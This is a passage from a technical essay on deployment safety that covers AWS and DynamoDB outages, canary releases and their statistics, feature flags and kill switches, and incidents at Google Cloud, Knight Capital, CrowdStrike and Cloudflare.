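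The empty record also prevented the Enactors from applying new plans, so people had to repair it by hand. AWS had installed three independent Enactors to make the system more reliable, and the fault arose from an interaction between two of them. This is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. Gergely of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter notes in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that AWS did not explain why the first Enactor was so slow.

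Engineers restored the DNS record by 2:25 a.m., but by then a second problem had developed in EC2, which rents out servers. EC2's control plane keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Customers' existing servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

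When DynamoDB returned, the control plane tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this a congestive collapse. As in the booking example, the servers were busy but finished nothing in time to be useful.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After several other attempts, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected control servers. Restarting helped because it emptied the servers' queues, which were part of the problem, and limiting new work kept them from filling up again. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

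The delayed work then overloaded the system that sends network settings to new servers. Customers could launch servers, but some servers had no working network connection for hours. AWS's load balancers began using these servers before their settings arrived, so health checks on otherwise working equipment alternated between failing and passing. The changing results overloaded the health-check system, which delayed more checks and triggered automatic failover between zones. Failover removed healthy capacity, leaving some customers' applications without enough to handle their traffic. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back into use.

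The load balancer failures also left Lambda short of servers. AWS slowed Lambda's queued work to leave room for calls that needed an immediate answer, an example of shedding load by priority. Engineers began lifting the limits on EC2 at 11:23 a.m., and EC2 was back to normal by 1:50 p.m.

AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, to restrict incoming work based on queue length, and to test how the lease system recovers. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale, but recovery after a long interruption loads a system differently than normal operation does.

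### DynamoDB, September 2015

Ten years earlier, a much smaller disturbance had overloaded DynamoDB itself. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a brief network fault at 2:19 a.m. on 20 September 2015 cut off some of the servers that store customers' data. Each of these servers must get a list of the portions of data it holds from a central metadata service. If the list does not arrive in time, the server stops accepting customers' requests and requests the list again.

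These answers had grown over the previous months as customers adopted a new indexing feature, and some already took nearly the full time allowed. AWS did not monitor their size closely enough to notice. When many storage servers requested them at once, answers exceeded the time limit and the servers retried. The extra load delayed routine checks from servers that the network fault had not affected, so those servers stopped accepting requests too. By 2:37 a.m., about 55% of customers' requests were failing. Huang and colleagues classify this incident as a metastable failure.

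The metadata service needed more capacity, but it was too busy to process the administrative commands to add it. At 5:06 a.m. engineers decided to pause requests to the service. This reduced retries, so they could add capacity and then let traffic return, and most customers had normal service by 7:10 a.m. The pause also disrupted SQS, Amazon's message-queue service. Its error rate had been only slightly higher than usual until then, but it rose sharply once SQS could no longer refresh its information from DynamoDB.

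The trigger in 2015 was brief, but the service was vulnerable because its normal response times were already close to the time limit. AWS therefore sensibly added capacity and lengthened the time limit, and it planned to divide the metadata service into many copies, each responsible for only some of the storage servers. In 2025 the trigger lasted over two and a half hours, long enough for a large backlog of expired leases to form in a different service. Because the number of leases to renew depends on how long an interruption lasts, that service needed a limit on how quickly it took on its backlog during recovery.

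## Releasing code in stages and reading the canary

Engineers can choose when and where to release new code, but not when a network link fails or traffic surges. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, new programs and configurations trigger most of the company's incidents. A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty change by releasing it to growing shares of machines or users, with checks between stages. Engineers call the first small group the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. The wait between stages, which gives problems time to appear, is called the bake time.

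Suppose a new version of the booking program fails one request in five, and the company needs ten minutes to notice and withdraw it. If every server runs that version, 1.2 million requests fail, compared with 12,000 if only 1% of traffic reaches it.

### Ordering the stages

The booking company has ten cells of ten servers each, so one server handles 1% of all requests. It could use this schedule:

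| Stage | Starts at | Requests on the new version | Bake time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts, on a spare server | 0 hours | almost none | 1 hour |
| One server in one cell | 1 hour | 1% | 1 hour |
| The rest of that cell | 2 hours | 10% | 24 hours |
| Two more cells | 26 hours | 30% | 4 hours |
| The other seven cells | 30 hours | 100% | 4 hours |

Staff get the new code first because they can describe a problem in detail. The single server then tests it on real customers' requests. The first full cell has the longest wait so that the test includes an evening peak, since some faults appear only under heavy load. A company with several regions would finish one region before starting on the others.

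Amazon's stages follow a similar order. AWS (2021), in comments to the US standards agency NIST, reprinted a 2020 article by its engineer Clare Liguori that describes a typical rollout. The first wave goes to a region with few requests, to limit the harm. The second goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. In Liguori's example, later waves cover three regions, then up to 12, then the rest. Each step within a region changes only one availability zone or cell. It begins with "one box", usually a single server that handles at most 10% of requests, and then replaces at most a third of the servers at a time. Amazon can spare a third because its services already have enough capacity to lose a zone, although much of that capacity would already be in use if a zone failed during a deployment.

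The steps between stages should not be too large. Appfarm, which makes a tool for building apps, halted a faulty rollout in May 2026. It had been moving releases from its early customers to its standard ones in a single step, so in its *Post-mortem* (2026) it promised to add a canary phase for risky changes.

Bake time helps only with faults that appear before it ends. If the new booking program slowly fills its server's memory and crashes after 20 hours, the first server crashes at hour 21, when only one cell has the new version. If the program takes 40 hours to crash, all ten cells have the new version by then.

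### Running two versions side by side

During a staged rollout, old and new versions run at the same time, for more than a day in the booking company's schedule. They read the same database and exchange messages, so each has to be able to process what the other writes.

Suppose the database records a seat as "B14" and the new version stores the row and the number separately. If new servers write that format immediately, old servers in the same cell cannot read those records and may sell the seats again. Rolling back the new version would make things worse, because then no server could read the new records.

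AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* recommends making such changes in two phases, which it calls Prepare and Activate:

1. The company releases a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one.
2. Once every server runs that version, the company releases another that writes the new format.

If the second release fails, the company can return to the first, which can read everything in the database. It can no longer return to anything older. The company should likewise add new database columns before any program needs them, and remove old ones only when no version it might restore still uses them.

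Changes to the messages servers send each other also need two phases. In an AWS example, servers send each other a heartbeat every five seconds, and engineers want to change the interval to ten. If updated servers started sending heartbeats less often right away, the others might mark them as failed. So the engineers first make every server tolerate a ten-second gap, and only then lengthen the interval.

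Amazon also tests mixed versions before a release reaches customers. In a test environment, it runs the new code on one server alongside others running the old code, typically for 30 minutes to an hour. Some teams add a checklist to each code review that includes whether engineers can roll the change back after deployment.

### Choosing what to compare

Engineers judge the canary by comparing it with a control group that still runs the old version. Google warns against comparing a service's performance before and after the release, because time is one of the biggest causes of change in any measurement. A Monday release, for example, would be compared with Sunday's traffic, and a concert sale at ten o'clock would make almost any version look bad.

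For the booking company, a good control is another server in the same cell, restarted with the old version at the same time as the canary. Without that restart, the canary may look slower just because its caches are still empty. When the rest of the cell moves to the new version, the company can leave one server on the old version as a control until the bake time ends.

Even a good control can fail to reveal a problem if both groups share a dependency. If the new version overloads the seat database with queries, both servers slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends also checking fixed limits, such as the maximum share of failed requests the company will tolerate.

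The company also has to choose what to measure. Google suggests ranking measures by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and keeping no more than about a dozen. Failed requests and response times are usually good choices. Processor use is a worse choice because it can rise without harming users, and engineers who see too many false alarms start to ignore the canary.

The monitoring software must record each measure separately for the two versions. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, but the error rate for the whole service rises to only 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise. The measurement period also matters. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the software counts errors per hour, half of the measured period falls before the release. Some faults do not affect any of the chosen measures, so engineers need other methods to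 find them.

### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose 0.1% of booking requests normally fail, and the company wants to detect a rise to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, the number of requests needed in each group is about:

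*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 23,500 requests, in which the old version would produce about 24 errors and the new one 47. A canary with 1% of the traffic receives 100 requests a second, so it needs about four minutes.

Other questions take much longer to answer:

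| What the company wants to detect | Canary requests needed | Time for a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rising from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 4 minutes |
| The same rise among purchases only, if they are 2% of requests | 23,500 purchases | 3.3 hours |
| Errors rising from 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 4.6 hours |
| At least one case of a fault that affects one request in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 minutes |

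In the last row, the fault has a 95% chance of occurring at least once. Solving 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.95 gives *n* ≈ 300,000 requests. But those requests would also contain about 300 ordinary errors, so nobody would notice one more unless the software classified it as a new kind of error. After a full release, the same fault would affect about 8,600 requests a day.

These times are for a busy hour. If traffic falls to a tenth overnight, each becomes ten times as long. They also assume that errors are independent, but a brief database fault can make hundreds of requests fail together. A real canary therefore usually needs more data than the formula gives. Amazon makes bake times depend partly on traffic, for example by waiting for at least 100 requests of a particular type. That is enough to reveal a feature that no longer works at all, but a fault that affects 1% of such requests has a 37%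 chance of not appearing in the first 100.

False alarms increase with the number of measures. If the company tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so it would stop nearly two-thirds of its good releases. Testing each measure at 0.25% brings that chance back to about 5%, but detecting the doubled error rate then requires about 44,700 requests, which take 7.5 minutes to arrive. Real measures tend to move together, so the true chance of a false alarm with 20 measures at the 5% level is probably below 64%.

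Repeated checks have a similar effect. If the software tests one measure at the 5% level ten times as data accumulates, and stops the release at the first bad result, it gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. The company should schedule a single test in advance or use a stricter level for the early checks.

### When to roll back automatically

Detecting a severe fault doesn't require careful statistics. If the canary fails one request in five, about 20 of its first 100 requests fail within a second, compared with an expected 0.1. The booking company could therefore follow two rules. Under the first, it restores the old version immediately if more than 5 of the canary's last 100 requests fail. Under the second, it compares the canary with its control after a fixed wait and restores the old version if the canary is clearly worse.

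Amazon's deployment software monitors an alarm that combines error rates, response times and the health of the servers. The alarm also covers the team's other services, because new code in one can break another. If the alarm goes off, the software rolls back all of the team's current deployments in that region, often before the on-call engineer has started working on the problem. The one-box stage has separate alarms for the single server, since its errors may be too few to noticeably change the total.

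AWS suggests that engineers who roll back a version in one place consider rolling it back in others, even if customers there have noticed nothing. For the memory fault in the booking program, this would prevent the remaining servers from crashing a few hours later.

How quickly a rollback works depends partly on how the company replaced the old version. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* explains that gradual replacement needs little extra capacity, but a rollback has to start the old version again. In a blue/green deployment, the company keeps a full copy of the old version running alongside the new one and can switch traffic back almost immediately. This requires twice the servers during the release. If all traffic moves at once, the company also loses its control group and has to compare the new version with the old version's past performance.

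### How Google judges a canary

Google had a central service for these decisions by 2018. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, report that it evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The program that carries out a rollout sends the service a list of the canary and control machines and the period to compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data to run its checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. It returns only "pass" or "fail", and the canary fails if any check fails. Google chose not to return a probability because each team would then have had to decide how to act on it.

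With many checks, this rule would produce many false alarms. To reduce them, the service records how each program behaved in earlier releases and ignores failures of any check that usually fails for that program. However, an engineer who keeps retrying a bad release adds its failures to the record, and the service may eventually ignore those too.

The engineers found it hard to measure the benefit because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been. They estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review. They also report more such reviews among groups that don't use it, though those groups may differ in other ways. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* quotes a rougher estimate from the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

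Smaller companies can use ready-made software. Google and Netflix announced Kayenta, a free canary tool based on Netflix's internal system (Kaul and Phillips, *Introducing Kayenta*). It gives each canary an overall score (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Such tools still take work to adopt. Pinterest planned six months for its automated canary system, which used Kayenta, with two or three people working on it, but needed about a year (Menezes, 2019).

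More recent systems reduce this work. AWS's container service, ECS, has had built-in canary releases since October 2025. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes software that finds the standard measurements each program emits and generates alerts from them. This works only if the programs use the same libraries and therefore report the same measurements. Generating many alerts automatically also brings back the problem of false alarms.

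### How Microsoft finds the rollout to blame

Engineers who compare one canary with one control assume that they know which change they are testing. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, more than 300 rollouts took place every day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of servers) received more than one in a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that works out which rollout caused a fault.

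Gandalf sorts error messages into types and predicts from the previous 30 days how often each should occur. It flags any count more than four standard deviations from the prediction. Each fault on a machine then counts as a vote against every component the machine recently received. Faults soon after an installation carry the most weight, while those before it count in the component's favour, because the rollout could not have caused them.

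Gandalf also checks where the fault occurs. In the published settings, at least 80% of the affected machines must have received the suspected component during the rollout. Without this check, the system wrongly attributed faults to far more rollouts. Finally, a statistical model trained on past rollouts uses the number of machines and customers affected to decide whether to stop the rollout.

Gandalf analyses the data at two speeds. A quick analysis covers the hour before and after each installation and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. In one case, a network update crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after installation because its script had missed one version of the hardware. Gandalf still identified the right update, although many others were in progress.

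Li and colleagues evaluated Gandalf over eight months between January and November 2018. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real faults that Gandalf caught.

| Rollouts | Result | Precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data plane | 155 critical failures caught | 92.4% | 100% |
| Control plane | 39 alarms (2 false), 2 faults missed | 94.9% | 99.8% |

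Gandalf's reported 100% recall for the data plane means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so it leaves out smaller faults that Gandalf may have missed. For the control plane, the reported recall is 99.8%, but 37 correct alarms and two missed faults give 37/39, or about 95%. The reported figure is close to the share of all 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf didn't miss a fault, and most of those deployments had no fault to find. Gandalf also stopped 99.2% of the rollouts it judged bad before they reached the main production regions, but that figure excludes bad rollouts it failed to recognize.

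Good detection is of little use if people overrule it. When Gandalf stopped one update in the canary regions, the responsible team said from experience that the update hadn't caused the errors, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found that the update was at fault. Engineers at Google also ignored failed canaries and released broken versions. Both companies responded by showing engineers the evidence behind each decision.

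### When the safeguard blocks the repair

Flagsmith sells a service that turns features of other companies' software on and off. Flagsmith's *When Canary Alerts Go Wrong* (2026) describes how the company's canary alarms delayed a repair. On 21 January 2026, Flagsmith released a version with a bug and rolled it back after a customer complained. The next day it released a corrected version. Twenty minutes later, alarms went off in Mumbai because the new version could not handle some customers' data.

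Flagsmith prepared another fix, but its deployment system rejected it in two American regions. Errors from the previous version had kept the alarms there active, and the system did not allow releases during an alarm. The alarms measured all traffic instead of only the traffic to the version under test. Engineers could not bypass the canary process, so they spent about three hours changing settings by hand across the company's regions. Flagsmith's public status report, *Data parsing issues in Edge API* (2026), covers a shorter period, from 16:56 to 18:40 UTC. It also records that one fix did not work for all customers and the company had to release another.

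The next day, Flagsmith added an option to skip the canary for urgent repairs. The option would have saved time, but using it removes the canary's protection when engineers are working in a hurry. Flagsmith's first corrected version was faulty, and without a canary it could have reached every region at once.

Amazon also blocks releases during an alarm but lets developers override the block to deploy a repair. For urgent changes, it shortens bake times instead of skipping stages and requires its most experienced engineers to review the change. The booking company could adopt a similar rule. An alarm would never block a return to the old version, and a repair would still spend five minutes on one server, where 30,000 requests are enough to detect a doubling of the error rate.

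For a longer-term fix, Flagsmith made each alarm count only errors from the version being deployed. The first release with the new alarms also rolled back, because two functions that process data in batches always took longer than the one-second limit. Newly started programs also set off alarms by responding slowly to their first requests. Flagsmith raised its limits and required more bad readings before an alarm went off. It also found that average response times ranged from 82 milliseconds in Sydney to 314 in Seoul, so one limit could not suit every region.

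### How long a full rollout should take

Published rollout times vary widely. More than 20% of Azure's rollouts lasted over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Amazon waits at least an hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later wave. A typical change at Amazon reaches every region in four or five business days. Datadog's eight-step rollout took at least seven weeks.

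Longer waits catch faults that are slow to appear, but they also delay repairs. Suppose a new version of the booking program fixes a bug that makes 0.1% of requests fail. Each day that the new version runs in only one cell, about 780,000 requests fail in the other nine. AWS may skip its standard stages for urgent security updates to its firewall rules.

Delays can also make releases riskier if changes accumulate. A team that completes five changes a day and waits 30 hours between releases puts about six changes in each release, and if one fails, the team has to work out which change caused it. Amazon avoids this by starting the next release as soon as the previous one leaves the first stage, so several versions are in progress at once, at different stages. Google advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's measurements. The two approaches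 are compatible if each version has its own cell or region.

Automation can save time without shortening the bake. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf cut the time for a full deployment by more than half, partly because teams no longer had to email each other about every suspicious error. Amazon's engineers usually do not watch their deployments. But some rollbacks still need a person, so Amazon avoids starting releases at night, on weekends and on holidays, and many of its teams also avoid Fridays and late afternoons.

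## Separating deployment from activation with flags and kill switches

A staged rollout limits how many servers run new code. Engineers can also install the code on every server but leave it inactive, then switch it on for a few users at a time. They do this with a feature flag, a setting that turns deployed code on or off without a new deployment.

Suppose the booking company writes a new seat map. Its programmers keep the old map in the program and add a check, so that the program draws the new map if a flag is on for the customer and the old one otherwise. The company deploys this version through its usual stages with the flag off. It then turns the flag on for staff, for 1% of customers, and eventually for everyone. If the new map fails, an engineer turns the flag off, and customers get the old map as soon as the servers read the new setting. Rolling back the release would take longer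 and would also remove its other changes.

A flag limits how many customers get a feature, but not how many servers run it. If the flag is on for 1% of customers, about 100 requests a second use the new map, or one a second on each of the company's 100 servers. A bug that makes the map show the wrong prices affects only those customers, but a bug that crashes the server could bring down all 100 servers within seconds. The company should therefore turn the flag on in one cell first.

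### Kinds of flag

Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) sorts flags by how long they last and how often their settings need to change. *Feature Toggles*, from the software-architecture guide arc42, adds who usually controls them.

| Kind | Use at the booking company | Usual lifetime | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release flag | Hide the new seat map until it is ready | Days to weeks | The engineers who wrote it |
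| Experiment flag | Compare two payment pages | Hours to weeks | Product managers and analysts |
| Operational flag | Disable a new search if it overloads the database | Until the search has proved itself | Operations staff |
| Kill switch | Turn off recommendations in an emergency | Years | Operations staff |

Hodgson treats a kill switch as an operational flag that a company keeps almost indefinitely. Engineers can change a release flag by deploying a new version, but they need to change operational flags without deploying.

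### Keeping each user in the same group

A customer who chooses a seat on the new map should not get the old one on the next page. The company could store each customer's group in a database, but then every check would depend on that database. Spotify's *What is a Deterministic Assignment?* describes how software can calculate the group instead:

1. Join the customer's number to a piece of text unique to the flag, called a salt.
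2. Hash the result and convert it to a number from 0 to 999, the customer's bucket.
3. Turn the feature on if the bucket is below the limit, which is 50 for a 5% rollout.

Every server gets the same answer without contacting another program. When the company expands the rollout to 20%, the limit rises to 200, and customers in buckets 0 to 49 keep the new map.

Without the salt, the same 5% of customers would receive every new feature first, and the company could not easily tell which feature had caused their errors. With a different salt for each flag, ten features at 5% each would reach about 40% of customers (1 − 0.95¹⁰), in groups that overlap only by chance.

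Unleash's *Hashing it Right* describes a related mistake in the company's own flag software. The software used the same hash to select 10% of users and then to divide them among versions of a feature. Because the first step had selected users by their hash values, the groups differed from their intended sizes by as much as 10–30%. Using a separate seed (a number that changes the hash) for the second step fixed this but moved some users to a different version.

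The method also needs an identifier that stays the same. A visitor who hasn't logged in may change groups after clearing the browser's cookies.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google released a faulty program region by region in 2025, yet it failed in every region at once. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report in full. The program, Service Control, checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. It runs separately in each region and reads policies from that region's database, but Google copies those policies to all regions almost instantly.

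On 29 May, Google began releasing a version of Service Control with an additional quota check. The new code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so every region looked healthy. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

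Google had built an off switch, which it calls a "red button", for the new check. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The switch was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the failure began, and the rollout finished within 40. About three-quarters of that time came after the diagnosis. The booking company would lose up to 18 million requests during a 30-minute delay between diagnosis and repair.

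Smaller regions recovered first, but us-central1, a large region, took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. So many copies of Service Control restarted there together that they overloaded the database they all read, and their retries lacked the backoff and jitter that would have spread them out. Engineers had to limit how quickly copies started and send some traffic to other databases. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled its status page.

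Google blames missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag. It normally uses flags to turn features on region by region and project by project, starting with its own projects. According to the report, with a flag "the issue would have been caught in staging", meaning in tests before the feature reached customers.

Lorin Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know this, since the fault did not appear in production until two weeks after the release. His doubt is reasonable because a flag lets code run but does not supply the input that makes it fail. Staging tests would have found the fault only if engineers had tried a policy with blank fields. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before 12 June, the blank policy would have crashed every region anyway, but if the flag had been on in only one region that day, only that region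 would have failed.

Congdon (2025) suspects that the team relied on the red button as its main protection, and concludes that kill switches are necessary but not sufficient. He thinks the most important correction Google promised was to copy data to regions gradually. Google also promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. The two measures complement each other, since engineers need to roll out both new code and the data that activates it in stages.

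### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million after reusing an old flag. The main account of the incident is an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault took nine years to develop:

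1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was meant to replace the old.
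4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work.

The exchange's programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag started Power Peg, which kept buying or selling shares after it had filled each order. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. The eventual loss was roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

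Like Google, Knight had staged the installation but not the activation. The new code had been on the servers for days when customers' orders began to use it on a single morning. Knight could have first sent one flagged order through each server, with a limit on how many shares it could trade.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on the warnings.

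Knight's attempted repair made the failure worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven correct servers, but orders still arrived with the flag set, so those servers started Power Peg too. When a flag has different effects in two versions of a program, engineers have to turn it off before they roll back the code. A new flag name would have avoided this problem because the old code would not have responded to it.

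Knight had no procedure for stopping the order router when it behaved abnormally. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, much smaller than the trading loss.

### The cost of keeping flags

Each on/off flag doubles the number of possible settings. With 20 flags, the booking company has 1,048,576 combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take about two years. Most flags do not affect one another, so the company can test the current production settings, then change each flag alone and each pair of flags. That takes 211 tests, or about three and a half hours, but misses faults that appear only when three or more flags are changed. The article *Feature Flag*, on Martin Fowler's website, recommends checking a flag only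 at the points where users enter a feature, which leaves fewer places for mistakes.

Removing old flags also reduces the number of combinations, but companies often fall behind. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced flags through the code histories of the container manager Kubernetes and the software development platform GitLab.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
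| Period studied | 8.5 years | 5 years |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags still active | 155 | 403 |
| Median survival | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any removed flag | 8 | 25 |

Bulk edits to the code inflate some of these counts. The difference in how long flags survive also largely reflects how often each project releases, since flags in both last about six release cycles. So a six-month-old flag may be overdue in one project and normal in another.

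Deciding which flags to remove takes judgement. Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020), in *Introducing Piranha*, explain that a flag that is on for every Uber user may be obsolete, or engineers may be keeping it as a kill switch, and the flag's author may have left the company. Their tool, Piranha, deletes code behind flags that appear obsolete and sends each change to the flag's author for approval. Uber had used it to remove about 2,000 flags by 2020.

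DoorDash had more than 56,000 flags in 2026 and was adding about 2,300 a month. It classified 1,659 as stale and estimated that removing one by hand took an hour or two. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to remove stale flags, because the cleanup tool Piranha could not trace DoorDash's flags across the several files each one is spread over. Engineers accepted the system's changes for 45 of 50 flags, 14 of them after revisions, at an average cost of $4.79 per flag. For the other five, the system left some obsolete code behind. The researchers saw no new bugs, but 50 removals at one company are too few to rule out rare ones.

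DoorDash's system reads each flag's live setting before it deletes anything, because the default written in the code may differ from the value customers receive. This difference also matters when a flag service fails. Suppose the booking company turned on its new seat map for everyone a year ago but left the default at "off". Running servers can continue with the last settings they received, but a server that starts during the outage has none and would use the old map, which nobody has tested for a year. The company should store a recent copy of the settings where new servers can read it without the flag service, and update the default after each rollout is complete.

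A mistaken flag change can also cause an outage by itself. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) reports that on 19 May 2025, a configuration change accidentally disabled a flag in the service that rents out virtual machines. Customers had problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes, including slow or failed attempts to create machines in two regions.

### Rules for a kill switch

Engineers need to test both the kill switch and the state it leaves behind. Power Peg had been broken for seven years before anyone ran it again. Hodgson worked with an online retailer that turned off many non-essential features just before popular products went on sale. The booking company could similarly turn off recommendations before each major concert sale, so that staff use the switch regularly and know how much capacity it frees.

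The switch must also be fast. The company should measure the time from the decision to use it until the last server has changed, including any approvals and any new software that engineers have to build. But a setting that reaches every server in seconds bypasses the stages that would reveal a mistake. A kill switch triggered an outage at Cloudflare in December 2025. A sensible compromise is to use the fast route only to turn features off, leaving the system in a state that engineers have already tested, and to turn them back on in stages.

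A kill switch is useless if it depends on what it is meant to stop. If the seat map crashes the booking program at startup, the program has to read the switch before it runs any of the map's code. The switch also should not depend on the seat database or the customers' login service. Engineers could keep a second way to set the switch, such as a small settings file on each server that they can edit through the emergency account.

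Finally, using the switch must not cause a worse failure. Turning off a cache, for example, could overload the seat database, much as Amazon's failed caches overloaded its supply-chain database. Turning off a login check would let anyone open other people's accounts, so that switch should block logins instead. The company also needs to decide beforehand who may use each switch and when. For a fault as fast as Knight's, a person may be too slow, so the company could have software stop ticket sales automatically if it detects that a concert has sold more tickets than it has seats.

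## Staging configuration, data and security updates

Besides feature flags, a running service reads other settings, such as prices, lists of blocked addresses and rules for spotting fraud. Companies that take days to release code often send these settings to every server within seconds.

One reason is that data can change much faster than a staged rollout can deliver it. The booking company's code takes 30 hours to reach its last cells. If its fraud software produces a new list of blocked addresses every five minutes, a list released at that pace would be 360 versions out of date when it reached the last cells. Data also seems safer than code because it leaves the program unchanged. But data determines which parts of a program run, so a new value can expose a fault that no earlier value had triggered, as Google's blank policy did. Finally, some changes are urgent, and once a fast channel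 exists for them, it is convenient to send all the other changes through it too.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out data files that describe suspicious behaviour, but without these stages, so even a customer on an older version could receive new data on the day CrowdStrike released it.

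CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of 19 July to a mismatch that was five months old:

1. In February, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the messages between Windows programs. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values.
2. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.
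3. Four data updates in March and April also had wildcards there, and they worked.
4. The July update required a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator approved it because the validator also assumed 21 inputs. Falcon then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

The validator had compared the file with the template's definition, not with what the code supplied. Loading the file into a real copy of Falcon and sending Falcon one of the messages it was meant to inspect would have revealed the fault.

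According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The outage disabled more than 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of them first, about 85,000 would have crashed. Even a short bake time would probably have revealed the fault, because a computer crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of such a message.

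Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Some crashed again after each restart, before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart them on a wired network, which connects faster, and, if that failed, to delete the file by hand. Computers with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of the usual number of computers were online by 29 July. A rollback plan for software on customers' computers has to cover those that cannot stay running long enough to download a fix.

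CrowdStrike changed the code to supply all 21 values and made Falcon check the length of its list before reading from it. It now tests every data update, releases it to successively larger groups with a bake time after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install it.

### Cloudflare, November 2025 to February 2026

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks for an estimated 20% of websites, according to IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026). When a customer changes a setting, 90% of the servers receive the change within seconds. Cloudflare used the same system for its own changes.

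*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a data file stopped most of the company's traffic. The file listed the traits of a request, called features, that a machine-learning model uses to detect bots. A database query generated a new version of the file every few minutes, which was then sent to every server. On 18 November, engineers were changing permissions on one part of the database at a time, and the query returned duplicate rows when it ran on a part they had already changed.

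Cloudflare's traffic software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Prince says the file doubled in size, which does not fully explain the rise from about 60 features to more than 200. The crash affected ChatGPT, Spotify, Uber, Zoom and other services, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

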